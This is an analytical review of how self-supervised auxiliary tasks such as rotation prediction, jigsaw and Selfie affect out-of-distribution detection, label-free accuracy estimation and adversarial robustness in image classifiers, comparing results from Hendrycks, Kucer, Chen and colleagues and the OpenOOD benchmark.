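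The rotation score improves every AUROC, but by very different amounts. It removes 79% of the wrongly ordered pairs on textures and only 29% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is the hardest case because its images resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show objects from other classes. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the detector still has to flag nearly 4,500 of the 10,000 familiar test images, about 100 fewer than the baseline.

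The AUROC can rise while the FPR95 hardly changes because the AUROC averages over all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas the FPR95 depends on the unfamiliar images that are hardest to detect. Many of those probably have an obvious upright position. A network that has learned the orientation of trucks can likely tell when a bus is upside down, so its rotation loss stays low on the bus but is high on a patch of gravel, which has no right way up.

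The rotation model differs from the baseline in both its training loss and its score. The KL term alone performs about as well as the baseline score in earlier work, so the gain must come from the rotation score, from better class features, or from both. Applying the baseline score to the rotation model would have separated these two effects, but the paper doesn't report that test.

### Learning from a single class

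The claim that self-supervision helps detect difficult outliers, those similar to the training data, rests mainly on another experiment, in which the detector trains on images from only one class. With CIFAR-10, it might train on horses and then have to distinguish new horses from the other nine classes. This setting has no classification loss, so the self-supervised task is the sole training objective rather than an auxiliary one.

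Hendrycks and colleagues make this task harder than rotation prediction alone. They apply four rotations to each image and shift it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels vertically and horizontally, which gives 36 versions. Three heads predict the rotation and the two shifts, and the detector adds up the probabilities of the correct answers over all versions. A high total means the image looks familiar, so the total needs a minus sign to serve as an anomaly score. The printed formula omits the minus sign, although the paper includes it for the rotation-only detector.

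The self-supervised detector's average AUROC over the ten CIFAR-10 classes was 90.1%, compared with 83.3% for rotation prediction alone and 64.8% for Deep SVDD, a method designed for one-class learning. The supervised baseline, which learned to separate the one class from a large collection of other photographs (a technique called Outlier Exposure), reached 87.3%. The self-supervised detector beat this baseline on eight of the ten classes and lost on airplanes and frogs. Combining the two methods raised the average to 95.6%, so the outlier photographs contribute something that the geometric tasks don't.

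On 30 ImageNet classes the gap was much larger, with the best self-supervised model at 85.7% and Outlier Exposure at 56.1%. Much of that gap comes from additions to rotation prediction. Plain rotation prediction reached 65.3%, and adding shifts raised it to 77.9%. Adding self-attention, a network component that compares distant regions of an image, raised plain rotation prediction to 81.6% without any new task. The paper lists no supervised model with self-attention, so the like-for-like advantage of rotation prediction is closer to 9 points (65.3% against 56.1%) than to 30.

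### Rotation prediction in the OpenOOD benchmark

Papers on OOD detection use different datasets and training recipes, so their results are hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested about 40 methods under common conditions, including the rotation method, which they call RotPred.

The benchmark separates near outliers (for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet) from far ones such as digits and textures. The table compares RotPred with the same baseline as before, the highest class probability. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

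| Familiar images | Near, baseline | Near, RotPred | Far, baseline | Far, RotPred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 92.68 | 90.73 | 96.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 76.43 | 77.76 | 88.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 81.59 | 90.13 | 92.56 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 76.52 | 85.23 | 90.00 |

The CIFAR-10 result holds up well in the main comparison, where RotPred ranks second on both near and far outliers. Outlier Exposure ranks first on near outliers, and LogitNorm, which normalizes the logits during training, ranks first on far ones. RotPred improves on the baseline for far outliers in every row, and on CIFAR-100 it has the highest AUROC on far outliers of any method.

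RotPred does less well on near outliers. It scores 3.8 points below the baseline on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 below on ImageNet-200, and its half-point gain on ImageNet-1K was measured without repeated runs. This pattern fits the idea that the rotation head mostly detects whether an image contains something with a recognizable upright position. The weight of the rotation loss could also be wrong for CIFAR-100, where RotPred lowers classification accuracy by 1.2 points.

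Rotation prediction also has a practical disadvantage on ImageNet-1K. ASH, which prunes a trained network's activations and needs no retraining, reaches 78.17% on near outliers and 95.74% on far ones. RotPred requires training an extra head and processing four copies of every image it scores.

These networks also had ordinary training, so the benchmark can't show whether RotPred's gains would survive adversarial training. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) examines the effect of the training loss, but the four losses it compares are all supervised.

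### Detection is not calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues promise better "uncertainty" in their paper's title, a term many readers would take to include calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The paper's first NeurIPS reviewer raised this point, writing that detecting outliers is a yes-or-no problem and that further experiments would have to show that the size of the scores is meaningful.

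AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated classifier. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tested temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by one constant. On CIFAR-10, it raised the baseline's AUROC from 88.03% to 88.09% on near outliers and from 90.73% to 90.97% on far ones. A method can thus change how confident a classifier is while barely affecting how well it detects outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues report no measure of calibration, so their evidence on uncertainty covers only detection.

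### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a classifier stayed calibrated on new data, its average confidence would give its accuracy without any labels. Rotation prediction offers another way to estimate accuracy, since we can rotate unlabelled images and count how often the rotation head is right. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) tested how well this works.

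Researchers trained a network with a class head and a rotation head, then made 500 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set using corruptions and other image transformations. Across these versions, the correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy was 0.977, where 1 means a perfect straight line. For 12 everyday object classes from the COCO photo collection, it was 0.883. The researchers fitted a line to these points and used it to predict classification accuracy on new test sets from rotation accuracy alone.

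The predictions were less impressive than the correlations. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, the line predicted an accuracy of 91.89% against a true 88.15%. Counting the images with a confidence above 0.9 gave a closer estimate, 86.85%. But the best threshold differs between datasets, and finding it requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. For a digit classifier on a differently drawn set of digits, the line predicted 53.10% against a true 65.52%, and every threshold that Deng and colleagues tried was further off.

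The relationship also holds only within one network, so higher rotation accuracy doesn't mean that one network classifies better than another. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, a VGG-11 network predicted 91.32% of rotations correctly and a ResNet-44 only 88.81%, but the ResNet classified more images correctly, 93.73% against 92.53%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the two accuracies fall together because a change in the images makes the shared features less suitable for both tasks.

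Deng and colleagues also tried jigsaw as the second task, which helps answer the reviewers' question of what is special about rotations. Jigsaw accuracy tracked classification accuracy almost as closely as rotation accuracy did, with correlations above 0.95. But adding jigsaw lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points, while rotation prediction left it unchanged within the variation between runs. Deng and colleagues name round objects and airplanes as cases where rotation prediction fails. The one-class detector of Hendrycks and colleagues also did worst on airplanes, with an AUROC of 77.5%.

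The close link between the two accuracies is a problem for the OOD score. If blur makes rotations harder to predict, the rotation loss rises, and the detector will score a blurred frog as less familiar even when the class head still classifies it correctly. Many detectors have this weakness. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted and restyled ImageNet-1K images as familiar, most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near outliers. The rotation head could therefore help a network classify corrupted images correctly while causing the detector to reject them.

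## A controlled comparison of where the self-supervised loss enters

The second NeurIPS reviewer of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper asked whether the robustness came from adding the rotation loss to training or from adding it to the attack. Kucer and colleagues tested the two separately in a 2021 preprint. The rotation head raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points when the attack targeted it, and not at all when it learned from clean images. A year later, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon trained each version ten times for *When does visual self-supervision aid adversarial training in improving adversarial robustness?*, and the gain fell to 0.9 points.

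### Four training schemes

The network is a ResNet-18. It trains for 100 epochs on 42,500 CIFAR-10 images, and the other 7,500 training images are used for validation. PGD takes ten steps in training and twenty in testing, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The test attack uses only the classification loss.

All four schemes train the class head on attacked upright images. Three of them add a copy of each image, rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and train the rotation head on it with λ = 0.5.

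- Baseline: ordinary adversarial training, with no copies.
- Clean copies: the copies reach the rotation head unaltered.
- Class-loss attack: PGD receives the upright images and the copies together, but maximizes only the classification loss.
- Joint attack: PGD receives both and maximizes the two losses together.

The loss that PGD maximizes is

$$L_{\text{PGD}}=L_{\text{class}}(x',y)+w\,L_{\text{rot}}(x'_r,r)$$

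where x′ is the upright image and x′_r the rotated copy, each with its own perturbation. The class-loss attack sets w to 0, and the joint attack makes it positive.

Each term depends on only one of the two images. With w = 0, nothing in the formula depends on the copy, so the gradient with respect to the copy is zero and PGD leaves it at its random starting point within the budget. If the formula is taken literally, training with the class-loss attack therefore gives the rotation head images with random noise instead of adversarial examples. The text, however, refers to adversarial versions of both batches. PGD could produce those by also maximizing the classification loss on the copies, but Kucer and colleagues write that they gave that term a weight of zero in most experiments.

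The formula also implies that the size of w doesn't matter as long as it is positive. If the rotation loss has a gradient of 0.004 at some pixel of the copy, w = 0.5 reduces it to 0.002, but PGD uses only the sign and takes the same step either way. Kucer and colleagues chose w = 0.5 because it gave the largest gain in robust accuracy. If their code follows the formula, the positive values they tried were in effect repeated runs of one experiment, and w = 0.5 did best by chance.

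The joint attack takes much less compute here than in the version by Hendrycks and colleagues. With one copy per image, it takes 22 forward-backward passes per training image, compared with 11 for the baseline and 44 or 55 with four rotations. Clean copies add only one pass.

### Why the class head needs upright images

The simplest way to combine the two tasks is to rotate every training image and train both heads on the result. Kucer and colleagues found that this reduced clean accuracy from 85.46% to 74.9% and robust accuracy from 44.69% to 36.60%.

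The class head now has to learn to classify images in four orientations, but the test uses only one of them. In 100 epochs, each training image appears upright about 25 times. Ordinary augmentation also rotates images, but usually by less than 45 degrees.

The 2022 paper includes a control showing that the rotated images cause the drop in accuracy and that the rotation task recovers a small part of it. The baseline averaged 85.16% clean accuracy and 46.00% robust accuracy. Using rotated images without a rotation head lowered these to 72.54% and 40.68%. Adding the rotation head and attacking only the class head raised them to 74.60% and 41.34%.

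This control also addresses the third NeurIPS reviewer's objection about data augmentation, which Hendrycks and colleagues had tested only on corrupted images. Augmentation alone lowers accuracy under attack by more than five points, so it can't be the source of a gain.

### The main comparison, with one run and with ten

The table shows percent accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. The preprint's figures come first, followed by averages over ten runs with standard deviations in brackets.

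| Scheme | Clean, 2021 | Robust, 2021 | Clean, ten runs | Robust, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.46 | 44.69 | 85.16 (0.44) | 46.00 (0.79) |
| Clean copies | 86.59 | 44.51 | 86.49 (0.50) | 43.59 (0.77) |
| Class-loss attack | 86.24 | 45.77 | 85.90 (0.39) | 46.23 (0.54) |
| Joint attack | 84.61 | 48.11 | 84.54 (0.53) | 46.88 (0.54) |

The clean accuracies hardly change between the two versions, but the robust accuracies do. In the preprint, the baseline is 1.7 standard deviations below its later average and the joint attack is 2.3 above its own, which widens the gap between them. Choosing the best w could explain part of the joint attack's high result, and something else in the set-up may have changed between 2021 and 2022.

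The average gain of 0.88 points is probably real. With ten runs on each side, the true gain is likely between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Clean accuracy falls by 0.6 points. As in the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, the gain grows with the attacker's budget, but only from zero at 3/255 to one point at 10/255.

Computing the self-supervised loss on clean copies works less well than the preprint suggested. It lowers robust accuracy by 2.4 points, well outside the variation between runs, and raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Computing the loss on examples from the class-loss attack gains 0.2 points over the baseline, too little to distinguish from zero.

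The step from clean copies to the class-loss attack is harder to explain, because it recovers 2.6 points of robust accuracy. A rotation head that learns from clean images can rely on fine detail that a small perturbation erases, so its loss can push the shared body to keep that detail. Random noise on the copies would make the detail less reliable. But random noise is mild compared with an attack, and a gain this large may mean that the code did attack the copies.

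Kucer and colleagues also compared the baseline with the joint attack on other networks. These comparisons are not based on ten runs, and the ResNet-18 row repeats the result from the preprint.

| Network and dataset | Clean, baseline | Clean, joint | Robust, baseline | Robust, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 76.84 | 75.87 | 43.58 | 44.35 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.46 | 84.61 | 44.69 | 48.11 |
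| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 86.04 | 86.03 | 45.83 | 47.94 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 84.85 | 82.97 | 46.00 | 48.10 |
| Wide ResNet 40-2, CIFAR-10 | 83.56 | 83.01 | 46.43 | 48.42 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.99 | 60.09 | 24.20 | 26.01 |

Robust accuracy rises in all six rows, which is unlikely to be luck. ResNet-18 has the largest gain on CIFAR-10, at 3.4 points, and is the only network in the table whose gain anyone checked with ten runs. The gains of about two points on the other residual networks might also shrink with repeated runs.

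### When clean copies help

For ℓ2 attacks, Kucer and colleagues found that clean copies raise accuracy when the test budget is smaller than the training budget and lower it when the test budget is larger. A larger λ makes this drop in accuracy worse.

The 2022 paper gives figures for the ℓ∞ norm, in percent:

| λ | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 85.46 | 66.98 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
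| 0.25 | 86.31 | 68.17 | 44.33 | 33.98 |
| 0.5 | 86.59 | 68.71 | 44.51 | 33.89 |
| 1 | 85.04 | 65.80 | 41.59 | 31.36 |
| 2 | 82.03 | 62.77 | 38.70 | 27.96 |

For λ up to 0.5, clean copies help against weak attacks and hurt slightly against strong ones. At λ = 1 and 2, they hurt at every attack budget, although the text describes larger weights as better below the training budget. In the ten-run averages for λ = 0.5, the benefit ends at a smaller budget, between 3/255 and 4/255.

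This may be another case of the trade-off that TRADES controls with β. Part of every update now comes from images without an attack, so the network moves partway back towards ordinary training, gaining clean accuracy but losing robustness. That would explain the results at small λ. At λ = 2, where clean accuracy falls as well, the rotation task is probably just crowding out classification.

The case for attacking the rotation head is also weaker in the ℓ2 results. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the class-loss attack and the joint attack give nearly the same accuracy, 66.18% and 66.15%. At budgets of 2.0 and 3.0, accuracy with the class-loss attack falls below the baseline, contrary to the preprint's text.

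### An attack on several objectives

Kucer and colleagues explain the joint attack as a form of ensemble adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples made against other models as well as against itself, so it meets a wider range of perturbations. Here the rotation classifier takes the place of the other models. An image made to fool both the rotation classifier and the class head should be a more general adversarial example than one made to fool only the class head, and a network that withstands it should be harder to attack.

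The formula only partly fits this explanation. The upright image carries a perturbation against the class head and the rotated copy carries one against the rotation head, so no single image has to fool both. The scheme is closer to adversarial training on two tasks that share a network body, where each task has to be robust on its own.

Two other results in the 2022 paper come closer to testing the explanation. In one, Kucer and colleagues add the rotation loss on the upright image to the attack as a further term, so that one perturbation has to serve both objectives. The best such version reaches a robust accuracy of 46.94%, practically the same as the 46.88% without the term. Clean accuracy rises from 84.54% to 85.15%, which recovers what was lost with the joint attack, but this setting is again the best of several.

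In the other test, both heads receive the same rotated image. Attacking both losses instead of only the classification loss lowers robust accuracy from 41.34% to 40.63%. This fits the expectation that a joint attack with one shared perturbation is weaker against the class head. Neither result suggests that robustness improves because a single image has to fool two classifiers.

### Jigsaw instead of rotations

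Kucer and colleagues also replaced rotation prediction with the jigsaw task. The jigsaw network has a robust accuracy of 47.57% under the joint attack, compared with 48.11% for the rotation network and 44.69% for the baseline. Its clean accuracy is 83.90%, compared with 84.61% for the rotation network. They conclude that there is nothing special about rotation prediction.

The results support this, since two single runs can easily differ by half a point. The rotation run was also unusually good, and the jigsaw result is above the ten-run average for rotations. This partly meets the second reviewer's request for a task without rotations.

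The comparison gives less support to the argument about shape. Both tasks depend on layout, so we would expect similar gains if layout matters, but also if any second task under attack would work. Kucer and colleagues don't include a texture-only control task, which would separate the two explanations.

### Pretraining on top of the auxiliary loss

Chen and colleagues proposed self-supervised pretraining under attack to improve robustness. Kucer and colleagues combined it with their own schemes, pretraining on rotated images perturbed by an attack with either an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ budget. Robust accuracies are in percent.

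| Pretraining | Then baseline | Then joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01 | 48.11 |
| ℓ2 | 45.91 | 47.37 |
| ℓ∞ | 43.70 | 47.16 |

With the auxiliary loss present, both pretrained networks do slightly worse than the one that starts from random weights. Pretraining may be redundant here because it and the auxiliary loss produce the same features in the network's body. When followed by ordinary adversarial training, ℓ2 pretraining gains 1.9 points and ℓ∞ pretraining loses 0.3.

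The baseline without pretraining scores 44.01% here and 44.69% in the main comparison, a difference of about 0.7 points between two runs of the same method. The standard deviation over ten runs is 0.79 points, which implies that two baseline runs typically differ by about a point. The 1.1-point gain that the preprint reports for the class-loss attack is therefore no evidence of an improvement, and the 1.9-point gain for ℓ2 pretraining is weak evidence.

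### Corrupted images after adversarial training

Hendrycks and colleagues tested only normally trained networks on corrupted images. Kucer and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. Their baseline's accuracy, averaged over all corruptions, is 78.36%. It rises to 80.23% with clean copies and 79.15% with the class-loss attack, but falls to 76.52% with the joint attack.

The ranking is the same as for clean accuracy. If these are the networks from the preprint's main comparison, 1.1 of the 1.9 points gained with clean copies also appear on uncorrupted images. Rotation prediction therefore gives some additional resistance to corruption after adversarial training, but far less than the 4.6-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues found on normally trained networks.

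When an attacker also perturbs the corrupted images, the ranking changes. The joint attack raises average accuracy from 32.20% to 36.22% for networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget and from 35.83% to 38.33% with an ℓ2 budget, while clean copies fall below the baseline in both cases. Clean copies are therefore a better choice than the joint attack only when fog and sensor noise are expected without an attacker.

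### Whether the attack has to include the rotation head

Hendrycks and colleagues found that leaving the rotation head out of the attack made little difference. But Kucer and colleagues conclude in a preprint that attacking both losses plays "a vital role", citing a difference of 2.3 points between the two kinds of attack.

That difference is 0.65 points in the ten-run averages. It is probably above zero, but Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably have called two such results similar, and comparing single runs would often fail to show it. The two papers differ more in the total gain they report, which is 5.6 points in one and 0.9 in the other.

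Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for two experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues rotate the image after perturbing it, so all four copies contain a perturbation made against the class head. The rotation head therefore learns from adversarial examples even if the attack ignores it. In the published formula of Kucer and colleagues, each copy has its own perturbation, which is only noise if the attack leaves out the rotation loss. Including that loss in the attack changes much more in the second setup than in the first.

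The number of rotations also differs. Using all four rotations of every image in each update makes the rotation gradient less noisy than using one random rotation per image. Neither paper compares one rotation with four under otherwise equal conditions, so using all four might produce a larger gain.

According to Kucer and colleagues, another difference is that Hendrycks and colleagues don't divide the self-supervised loss by the number of images, and that dividing gives consistently better results. The formula printed by Hendrycks and colleagues does divide by four, so the remark may refer to their code. The division can't matter in an attack on separate copies, for the same reason that w can't. It can matter when both losses act on one perturbation, because summing over four rotations instead of averaging gives the self-supervised loss four times as much weight relative to the classification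 loss.

Architecture explains little of the difference between the two gains. Kucer and colleagues gained 2.0 points with the same 40-2 Wide ResNet that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Their baseline was 1.6 points better than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and their rotation model was 2.0 points worse, so both differences contribute to the gap. The learning rate schedules also differed. One study used a cosine schedule, and the other cut the rate tenfold every 40 epochs.

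Kucer and colleagues also choose which model to test by its clean accuracy on the validation images. Clean accuracy often keeps improving after robust overfitting begins, so this rule tends to pick a model past its most robust point. The benefit of early stopping reported in the work that documented *robust overfitting* is several times the gains discussed here. All four schemes follow the same rule, which keeps the comparison fair, but a scheme that only overfits more slowly would come out ahead. Choosing by robust validation accuracy would have shown whether the 0.9-point difference remains.

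The preprint covers one dataset and two architectures, and the 2022 paper adds CIFAR-100 and more networks. Both report accuracy under PGD attacks, with twenty steps in the main experiments. Kucer and colleagues report no results with AutoAttack, which had been available since 2020, so a gain of less than a point could still reflect a loss surface that is slightly harder for PGD to search rather than greater robustness.

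## Pretraining on several self-supervised tasks before adversarial fine-tuning

In their CVPR 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues use self-supervised tasks for pretraining instead of co-training, then fine-tune the network adversarially. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-20 is 54.64%, compared with 47.22% for adversarial training from random weights. Pretraining accounts for about half of that difference. The rest comes from averaging the predictions of three networks, which can raise accuracy with or without self-supervision.

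### The grid of experiments

The classifier is a ResNet-50v2, which has four blocks of layers. Pretraining sets the weights of the first three blocks, and the fourth starts from random values. In a standard ResNet-50, the fourth block holds more than half of the parameters, so most of the network's weights are still random when fine-tuning begins.

Pretraining is either skipped, done on unaltered images (standard), or done on images that PGD perturbs to raise the self-supervised loss (adversarial). The self-supervised task is Selfie, rotation prediction or jigsaw. Fine-tuning can be partial, with the first three blocks frozen, or full, and either kind can be standard or adversarial. Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same CIFAR-10 training images, so extra data can't explain a gain.

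PGD takes ten steps in training and twenty in testing. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 8/225, which would be about 9/255. This is almost certainly a misprint for 8/255, since Chen and colleagues write that they follow the settings of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD-20, in percent.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
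|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, standard | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 |
| None | Full, adversarial | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 |
| Standard | Full, standard | 95.09 / 0.00 | 95.45 / 0.00 | 93.93 / 0.00 |
| Standard | Full, adversarial | 85.56 / 50.42 | 86.66 / 50.95 | 85.18 / 50.94 |
| Adversarial | Partial, standard | 78.93 / 6.30 | 86.83 / 18.22 | 80.47 / 2.68 |
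| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 74.30 / 37.65 | 82.32 / 45.10 | 72.76 / 32.59 |
| Adversarial | Full, standard | 94.69 / 0.00 | 94.79 / 0.00 | 93.06 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 86.02 / 51.05 | 85.66 / 50.40 | 84.50 / 49.61 |

The table covers eight of the twelve possible combinations of three pretraining options and four fine-tuning options. Two of the missing combinations would freeze random weights, which makes little sense. The other two would freeze a body that had standard pretraining, and would have shown how much of the robustness in the partial fine-tuning rows depends on adversarial pretraining.

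### Most of the robustness comes from fine-tuning

Full standard fine-tuning leaves robust accuracy at 0.00%, even when the network learned its self-supervised task on adversarial examples, because all the weights can change and the standard classification loss doesn't reward robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports a milder effect on ImageNet, where self-supervised models are generally more robust than supervised ones, but fine-tuning narrows the gap considerably.

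Freezing the first three blocks preserves some robustness. Robust accuracy is between 2.68% and 18.22% with standard fine-tuning of the last block, and adversarial fine-tuning raises it by 27 to 31 points. The rotation network then reaches 45.10%, about two points below the baseline, although its first three blocks were trained without class labels. Selfie and jigsaw do much worse. So the frozen features can support a fairly robust classifier, but the last block must also be trained adversarially.

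With full adversarial fine-tuning, pretraining raises robust accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points, from 47.22% without pretraining. Adversarial training alone therefore reaches at least 92% of the final robust accuracy.

### An attack during pretraining makes little difference

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, standard pretraining does about as well as adversarial pretraining, although they present the paper as a case for robust pretrained models and the abstract highlights a gain of 3.83 points from adversarial pretraining with Selfie. Standard pretraining gives 50.42% with Selfie, 50.95% with rotations and 50.94% with jigsaw, while adversarial pretraining gives 51.05%, 50.40% and 49.61%. Adding the attack to pretraining therefore gained 0.6 points for Selfie but lost 0.6 for rotations and 1.3 for jigsaw.

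None of these differences means much on its own, since two runs of the same method typically differed by about a point in Kucer and colleagues' experiments.

 

The same jigsaw network scores 49.61% in the grid but 48.83% in two later tables. The baseline is also a single run, shared by all three tasks, so a baseline score that was low by chance would inflate all six gains.

Chen and colleagues also tried a third kind of pretraining, which replaced the attack with randomized smoothing, a defence based on random noise. After full adversarial fine-tuning, the results were 50.23%, 51.25% and 50.94%. (The jigsaw entry matches standard pretraining in clean accuracy, robust accuracy and epochs, so it may be a copying error.) All nine results lie within 1.7 points of each other, whether pretraining used an attack, noise or neither. Adversarial pretraining uses ten attack steps, so it needs eleven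 passes through the network per image, while standard pretraining needs one. This extra computation is hard to justify if full adversarial fine-tuning follows.

Pretraining with an attack rather than noise matters more when the body stays frozen during fine-tuning. When only the last block is adversarially fine-tuned, pretraining with noise gives 30.57% for Selfie and 34.23% for rotations, compared with 37.65% and 45.10% for adversarial pretraining. For jigsaw, noise does slightly better.

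Pretraining also seems to help differently from co-training. Co-training with Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation head slightly lowered clean accuracy, whereas standard rotation pretraining raises it by 1.9 points and robust accuracy by 3.7. About half of the robust gain is therefore better recognition, which one would expect from good starting features even if they had nothing to do with robustness.

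### Fewer epochs, and a possible problem with the baseline

The selected baseline network comes from epoch 99 of fine-tuning, and the selected pretrained networks come from epochs 45 to 60. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining saves about half of the fine-tuning time. That figure excludes the pretraining epochs, so pretraining saves time overall only for someone who already has a pretrained body or wants to reuse it for several classifiers.

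Some of the three-point gain in robustness could also come from taking the baseline from too late an epoch. Chen and colleagues choose the epoch by clean accuracy, which can miss robust overfitting. All the networks follow the same schedule, in which the learning rate falls tenfold at epochs 30 and 50, but the baseline trained for about 50 epochs after the second drop and the pretrained networks for ten at most. However, a figure caption describes the epoch counts as the time needed to reach the best robust accuracy. If that is correct, the baseline was still improving at epoch 99, and late selection does not explain the gain.

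*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, a follow-up by Jiang, Chen and colleagues that shares two authors with the original paper, makes the concern more serious. It retested Selfie pretraining on a ResNet-18, fine-tuned with TRADES and chose the epoch by robust validation accuracy. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 49.36% to 49.83%. The network, the loss and the selection rule all changed, so it isn't clear which of them shrank the gain from 3.83 points to 0.47. But in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, rotation prediction also added much less to TRADES than to PGD training.

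Selfie pretraining helped more where labels were scarcer. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy from 49.12% to 54.63% and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 24.75%. They also removed most of the labels from CIFAR-10, trained one network on the labelled images to guess the missing labels, and then adversarially trained a second network on all the images. With 10% of the labels, pretraining left robust accuracy unchanged at about 50.4%. With 1%, or 500 labelled images, it raised robust accuracy from 30.46% to 37.75%. The guessed labels were right 46.75% of the time with pretraining and 37.67% without it, which probably explains much of that gain.

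### Training on three tasks at once

Chen and colleagues also pretrain one body on Selfie, rotation prediction and jigsaw together. The three tasks share the first three blocks of the network. Rotation prediction and jigsaw each add their own residual block and classifier, and Selfie adds a transformer, a network component that combines the features of the visible patches. In the loss, every task has its own perturbation:

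$$\min_{\theta,\{\theta_i\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3}L_i(\theta,\theta_i,x+\delta_i)+\lambda\log\det(G^{\top}G)\Big]$$

θ is the shared weights, θᵢ is the weights specific to task i, and Lᵢ is that task's loss. Each column of G is the gradient of one task's loss with respect to that task's perturbation, scaled to length 1, so the entries of GᵀG are the cosines of the angles between the gradients.

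For two gradients at an angle φ, the determinant is 1 − cos²φ. At 90° the determinant is 1 and its logarithm is 0, the highest possible value. At 60° the determinant is 0.75 and the logarithm is −0.29. At 10° the logarithm is −3.5, and it goes to minus infinity as the gradients align. With three gradients that are all 60° apart, the determinant is 0.5 and the logarithm is −0.69.

The term comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which applies it to the probabilities that each network in an ensemble gives to the wrong classes. The determinant equals the squared volume that these probability vectors span, so it is largest when they are orthogonal. If the networks give different wrong classes the highest probability, an adversarial example for one network should be less likely to fool the others.

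Pang and colleagues subtract the diversity term from the loss that the networks minimize, so training favors diverse networks. The formula of Chen and colleagues instead adds the term inside the attacker's maximization, so the attack favors perturbations at which the three gradients point in different directions. This fits the stated aim of defending against attacks from diverse directions. But the weights minimize the same expression, so the formula as printed also favors weights that make the gradients more alike. It therefore produces diverse attacks on the shared body, but training on it does not encourage different weaknesses for different tasks.

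It is also unclear how much the term can affect training. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so they are almost orthogonal and the logarithm is within a thousandth of its maximum. The term can only matter if the tasks' gradients are much more alike than random directions. That is plausible, since the gradients pass through the same three blocks, but Chen and colleagues don't report the angles between them in the main paper.

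### Whether the tasks leave different weaknesses

Combining tasks could help if networks pretrained on different ones fail on different images. Chen and colleagues checked this with transfer attacks: they made adversarial examples against each of the three fine-tuned networks and tested the other two on them. The table gives the percentage of all 10,000 test images that the network in each row then misclassified.

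| Network tested | Attack on Selfie network | Attack on rotation network | Attack on jigsaw network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 48.95 | 37.75 | 36.65 |
| Rotation | 38.92 | 49.60 | 38.12 |
| Jigsaw | 38.96 | 39.56 | 51.17 |

Most adversarial examples that fool one network also fool the others. Transferred attacks produce error rates 10 to 15 percentage points lower than attacks on the network itself, but both rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The rotation network misclassifies 14.3% of clean images. Its own adversarial examples add about 35 points to that, and those made against the Selfie network add about 25, or 70% as many. For the other pairs, the share is between 65% and 70%.

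Chen and colleagues also examined which images the transferred attacks worked on. They report that about 14% of the examples made against the Selfie network fooled only the rotation network and another 14% fooled only the jigsaw network. These percentages agree with the transfer table if they are shares of the images that fooled at least one of the two networks, which make up about 45.3% of the test set. In that case, 32.6% of all test images fooled both networks, about 6.4% fooled only the rotation network, and about 6.4% fooled only the jigsaw network.

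Two networks pretrained on the same task from different random starting weights would also disagree somewhat. The paper doesn't compare such a pair, so its evidence doesn't show that the pretraining tasks caused the differences. Whatever their cause, the differences can make an average of the networks more robust.

### Two different ensembles

The paper uses the word "ensemble" for two methods. One pretrains a single network on all three tasks, as described above. The other fine-tunes three networks separately, each pretrained on a different task, and averages their predictions. The further gain of 3.59 points reported in the abstract came from averaging predictions, but the abstract mentions it right after combining pretraining tasks, so readers could attribute it to joint pretraining.

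| Model | Clean | PGD-20 | Networks at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no pretraining | 84.72 | 47.22 | 1 |
| Selfie pretraining | 86.02 | 51.05 | 1 |
| Joint pretraining, without the diversity term | 84.44 | 49.53 | 1 |
| Joint pretraining, with the diversity term | 83.00 | 52.22 | 1 |
| Average of rotation and Selfie networks | 86.51 | 53.83 | 2 |
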